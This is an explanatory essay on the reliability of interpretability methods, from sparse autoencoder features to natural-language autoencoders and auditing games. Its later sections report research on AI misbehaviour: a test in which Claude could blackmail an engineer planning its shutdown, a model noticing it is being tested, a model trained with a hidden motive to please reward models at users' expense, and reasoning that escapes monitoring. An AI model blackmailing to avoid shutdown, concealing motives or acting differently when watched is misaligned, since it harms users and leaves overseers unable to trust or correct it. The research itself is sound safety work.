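Small autoencoders are more consistent across runs than larger ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes five runs with 15 features each, in which an average of 93.3 percent of features matched between any two runs. For larger autoencoders, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of features persist across seeds, and recommends that researchers routinely report this share.

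Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About half the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. On average, a feature reappeared in three quarters of the runs. This is much higher than 30 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because these autoencoders were smaller and Gerasimov and colleagues required only one of a feature's two directions to match.

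Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details, such as punctuation or word fragments.

Although the unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, two people can describe the same map without sharing an axis, one using distances north and east and the other using distances northeast and northwest.

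Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by creating artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but divided up the plane differently from run to run. This shows one way unstable features can arise, though they don't claim that it accounts for all of them in real models.

A claim about one feature is therefore safer if the feature reappears with other seeds. If the feature doesn't reappear, a broader claim about its region may still be right.

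### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A method that finds what a model has learned should find much less in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had another language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. They measured how well each description predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained models.

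One likely reason is that language itself has structure. A random network still starts from the same numbers each time the same word appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word different random numbers, the scores fell to about chance.

Features in trained models became less tied to single words in the later layers, while those in random networks stayed simple. The description scores did not reflect this difference. Stability across seeds showed the difference better when Gerasimov and colleagues compared a trained GPT-2 with a random one, because few of the random network's features reappeared reliably.

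Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the model. In some versions they kept the feature directions at or near random values. In another they froze the weights that detect each feature. They compared these restricted autoencoders with fully trained ones on four standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
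|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Autoencoders with largely random features do nearly as well on all four tests as ordinary ones. The tests share this fault, so their agreement can make an autoencoder seem better supported than it is. The restricted versions were not entirely random, though. In one of them, a direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for some learning.

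Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a concern for safety research, because a model might rarely use the feature that matters most.

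### The assumption that features are directions

Sparse autoencoders rely on the idea that a model's activity is a sum of features, each with its own direction. If x is the list of activations, then

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is a direction and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. Most of the a's are zero for any given text. Several other methods also look for directions:

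| Method | Does it look for directions? | What else it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Researchers have named the right property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Only a few features are active at once |
| Difference between average activities | Yes | The two sets of texts differ mainly in the trait of interest |
| Ablation or patching of a whole attention head | No | The head is a sensible unit |
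| Altered training | No | The alteration leaves the rest of the model's development much the same |

Paulo and Belrose cite research suggesting that some features are irreducibly nonlinear, and think that different autoencoder runs might break these features into straight directions in different ways. For example, the networks that learned modular addition placed numbers on a circle. Describing the circle takes two directions, but any two perpendicular directions in its plane will do, so two researchers could find different pairs and be equally justified in calling those directions features.

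A probe, an autoencoder and a difference between averages can all return a direction even if the model represents the property in some other way. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that directions are the right units.

Steering shows only that a direction affects a model's behavior. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, adding a direction to a model's activity clearly changed what the model did. But Korznikov's restricted autoencoders were as good at targeted changes as the fully trained ones, so a direction can be useful for control without being one of the model's own units.

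### When the rest of the model makes up for the damage

Ablating a whole attention head avoids the assumption about directions, but later components can partly compensate for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda studied this compensation in 2024, and Hu and colleagues report that its size varied from text to text.

Suppose an attention head adds 10 points to the right answer's score. If a researcher removes the head and later components make up 7 of those points, the measured loss is only 3. Repeating the ablation on more texts would give a more precise average, but that average would still be too low. Patching and other interventions can have the same problem, because the rest of the model responds to those changes too.

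Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that suggests a way around this. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of a region at the front of its brain predicts the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half in 2016, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each half could evidently restore the other, which silencing only one at a time would not have shown. Removing attention heads in combination could reveal similar backups in a language model, although the number of possible combinations grows very fast with the number of heads.

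Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little for few-shot learning in larger models calls for some caution, because other components may have partly compensated for the ablated heads. Şahin and colleagues reached a compatible result by changing the training instead, so compensation after ablation can't explain theirs. However, a model trained without strong induction heads might still develop a substitute.

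### Proposals for stricter inference

Hu and colleagues want researchers to move from observations to mechanisms in separate steps. After choosing a unit, they should show that the model uses the information the unit carries. Next they should work out what job the unit does and how that job depends on others. Finally, they should check what stays the same across seeds, tasks and models. If the units vary but a larger pattern is stable, they should go back and consider whether that pattern is the better unit. At each step, they should ask how far the result depends on the method of measurement.

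The proposal draws on mistakes in neuroscience. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize it. Researchers who stopped at the first result would overestimate how much of the brain is involved in the decision.

These steps help identify missing evidence, but they do not determine how much evidence is enough. They also provide no rule for weighing conflicting methods, which was Stegenga's complaint about robustness in general.

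Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a test for a narrower question: do two models solve a task in the same way? The test does not require anyone to describe the algorithm. Researchers first make variants of each model by changing parts that play no role in the task. They then check whether a model's activity is more like that of its own variant or that of the other model. If both models use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is

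congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, with two comparisons in each, and s counts how often a model's own variant is closer. If that happens half the time, s equals n and the score is 1. If it happens every time, s equals 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and built 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score reflected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

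They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share another. The new scores fit this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

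The result for real models depends partly on the earlier circuit studies, because Sun and Toneva used them to identify which parts of each model were irrelevant before making the variants. The XOR experiments suggest that such a circuit may be one of many. Models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which might raise the score even if their algorithms differ. The 600 purpose-built models are better evidence that the test works.

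### Several motives for the same behavior

A model's goals are harder to identify than its method for completing a sentence, because different goals can produce the same behavior. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail the engineer. If Claude doesn't blackmail the engineer, it may be unwilling to blackmail anyone, or it may have realized that the situation is a test.

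*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can help separate such possibilities. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short text, and another copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely matching the original activation. In the blackmail test, the texts included phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", even where Claude had written nothing similar.

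Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs in the texts that Claude suspected it was being tested. These appeared in 16 percent of cases in an evaluation of destructive actions during coding, and on 26 percent of the problems in a standard coding benchmark. The figure was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations.

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure indirectly. When they rewrote test inputs to be more realistic, signs of suspicion became less common, as they should if the measure works. But the texts can be wrong. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one text quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't there. The tool also relies on reconstruction, and Korznikov and colleagues found that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when it misses most of the true features.

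Another case from Anthropic had stronger support. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Judging by the texts produced from its activations, the model seemed to have taken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. The examples came from outside the model's activations, so they were a better check on this interpretation than a second way of reading the same activations.

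### Audits with a planted motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a motive they had deliberately given a model. The researchers trained the model to please reward models, the automatic graders used in training, even at the user's expense. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its motive. Three found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

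A later version of the game uses a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which one hidden objective drives dozens of odd behaviors. The model puts chocolate in every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. An auditor could invent a separate reason for each behavior, but wins only by finding the objective behind them all.

According to Anthropic, interpretability tools had helped auditors win in earlier experiments by leading them to the training data that caused the behavior. In a real case, such data might be very rare, or no particular data might be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had automated auditors investigate the model without its training data. The auditors found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

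That is a large improvement, but an audit that finds nothing would still be only slightly reassuring. Suppose that half of all models had a hidden motive, that an audit found it 15 percent of the time, and that audits never gave a false alarm. After an audit that found nothing, the probability of a hidden motive would be

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The audit would have lowered it only from 50 to 46 percent. Repeating the audit would help if the attempts failed for unrelated reasons, but not if the tool always missed the same sort of motive.

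Researchers can estimate a success rate like this only because they planted the motive and so know the right answer. Cajal's generation had no brain whose connections they already knew, so they could compare stains with one another but could not measure how often silver chromate stopped before the end of a fiber. Interpretability researchers also know the right answer when they test methods on artificial features or purpose-built transformers.

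An experiment with a planted answer can reveal only the errors that its design allows. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial features as directions, so their experiment could not test whether real features are directions. In the auditing game, researchers deliberately trained a single motive into the model, and it produced many strange habits. A goal that arises in ordinary training might be weaker, appear only in certain situations, or compete with other goals. It might also produce no behavior odd enough to prompt an investigation. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

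Emergent misalignment is closer to the real problem, because nobody directly trained the models to be broadly malicious. But later researchers still knew which training had caused the change and could compare the models before and after it. An auditor who suspects that a model developed a goal over the whole of training may have no unaffected version to compare it with.

### What Anthropic now expects from its tools

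Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how its models work. It has since moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

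Lindsey's December 3 update reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team also uses interpretability to investigate why models have misbehaved, including in recent cybersecurity incidents, but does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defense.

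The need for them is growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Written reasoning is one of the few checks on a model's motives that don't depend on interpreting its activations, so as it becomes less useful, researchers will find it harder to confirm what they infer from those activations.
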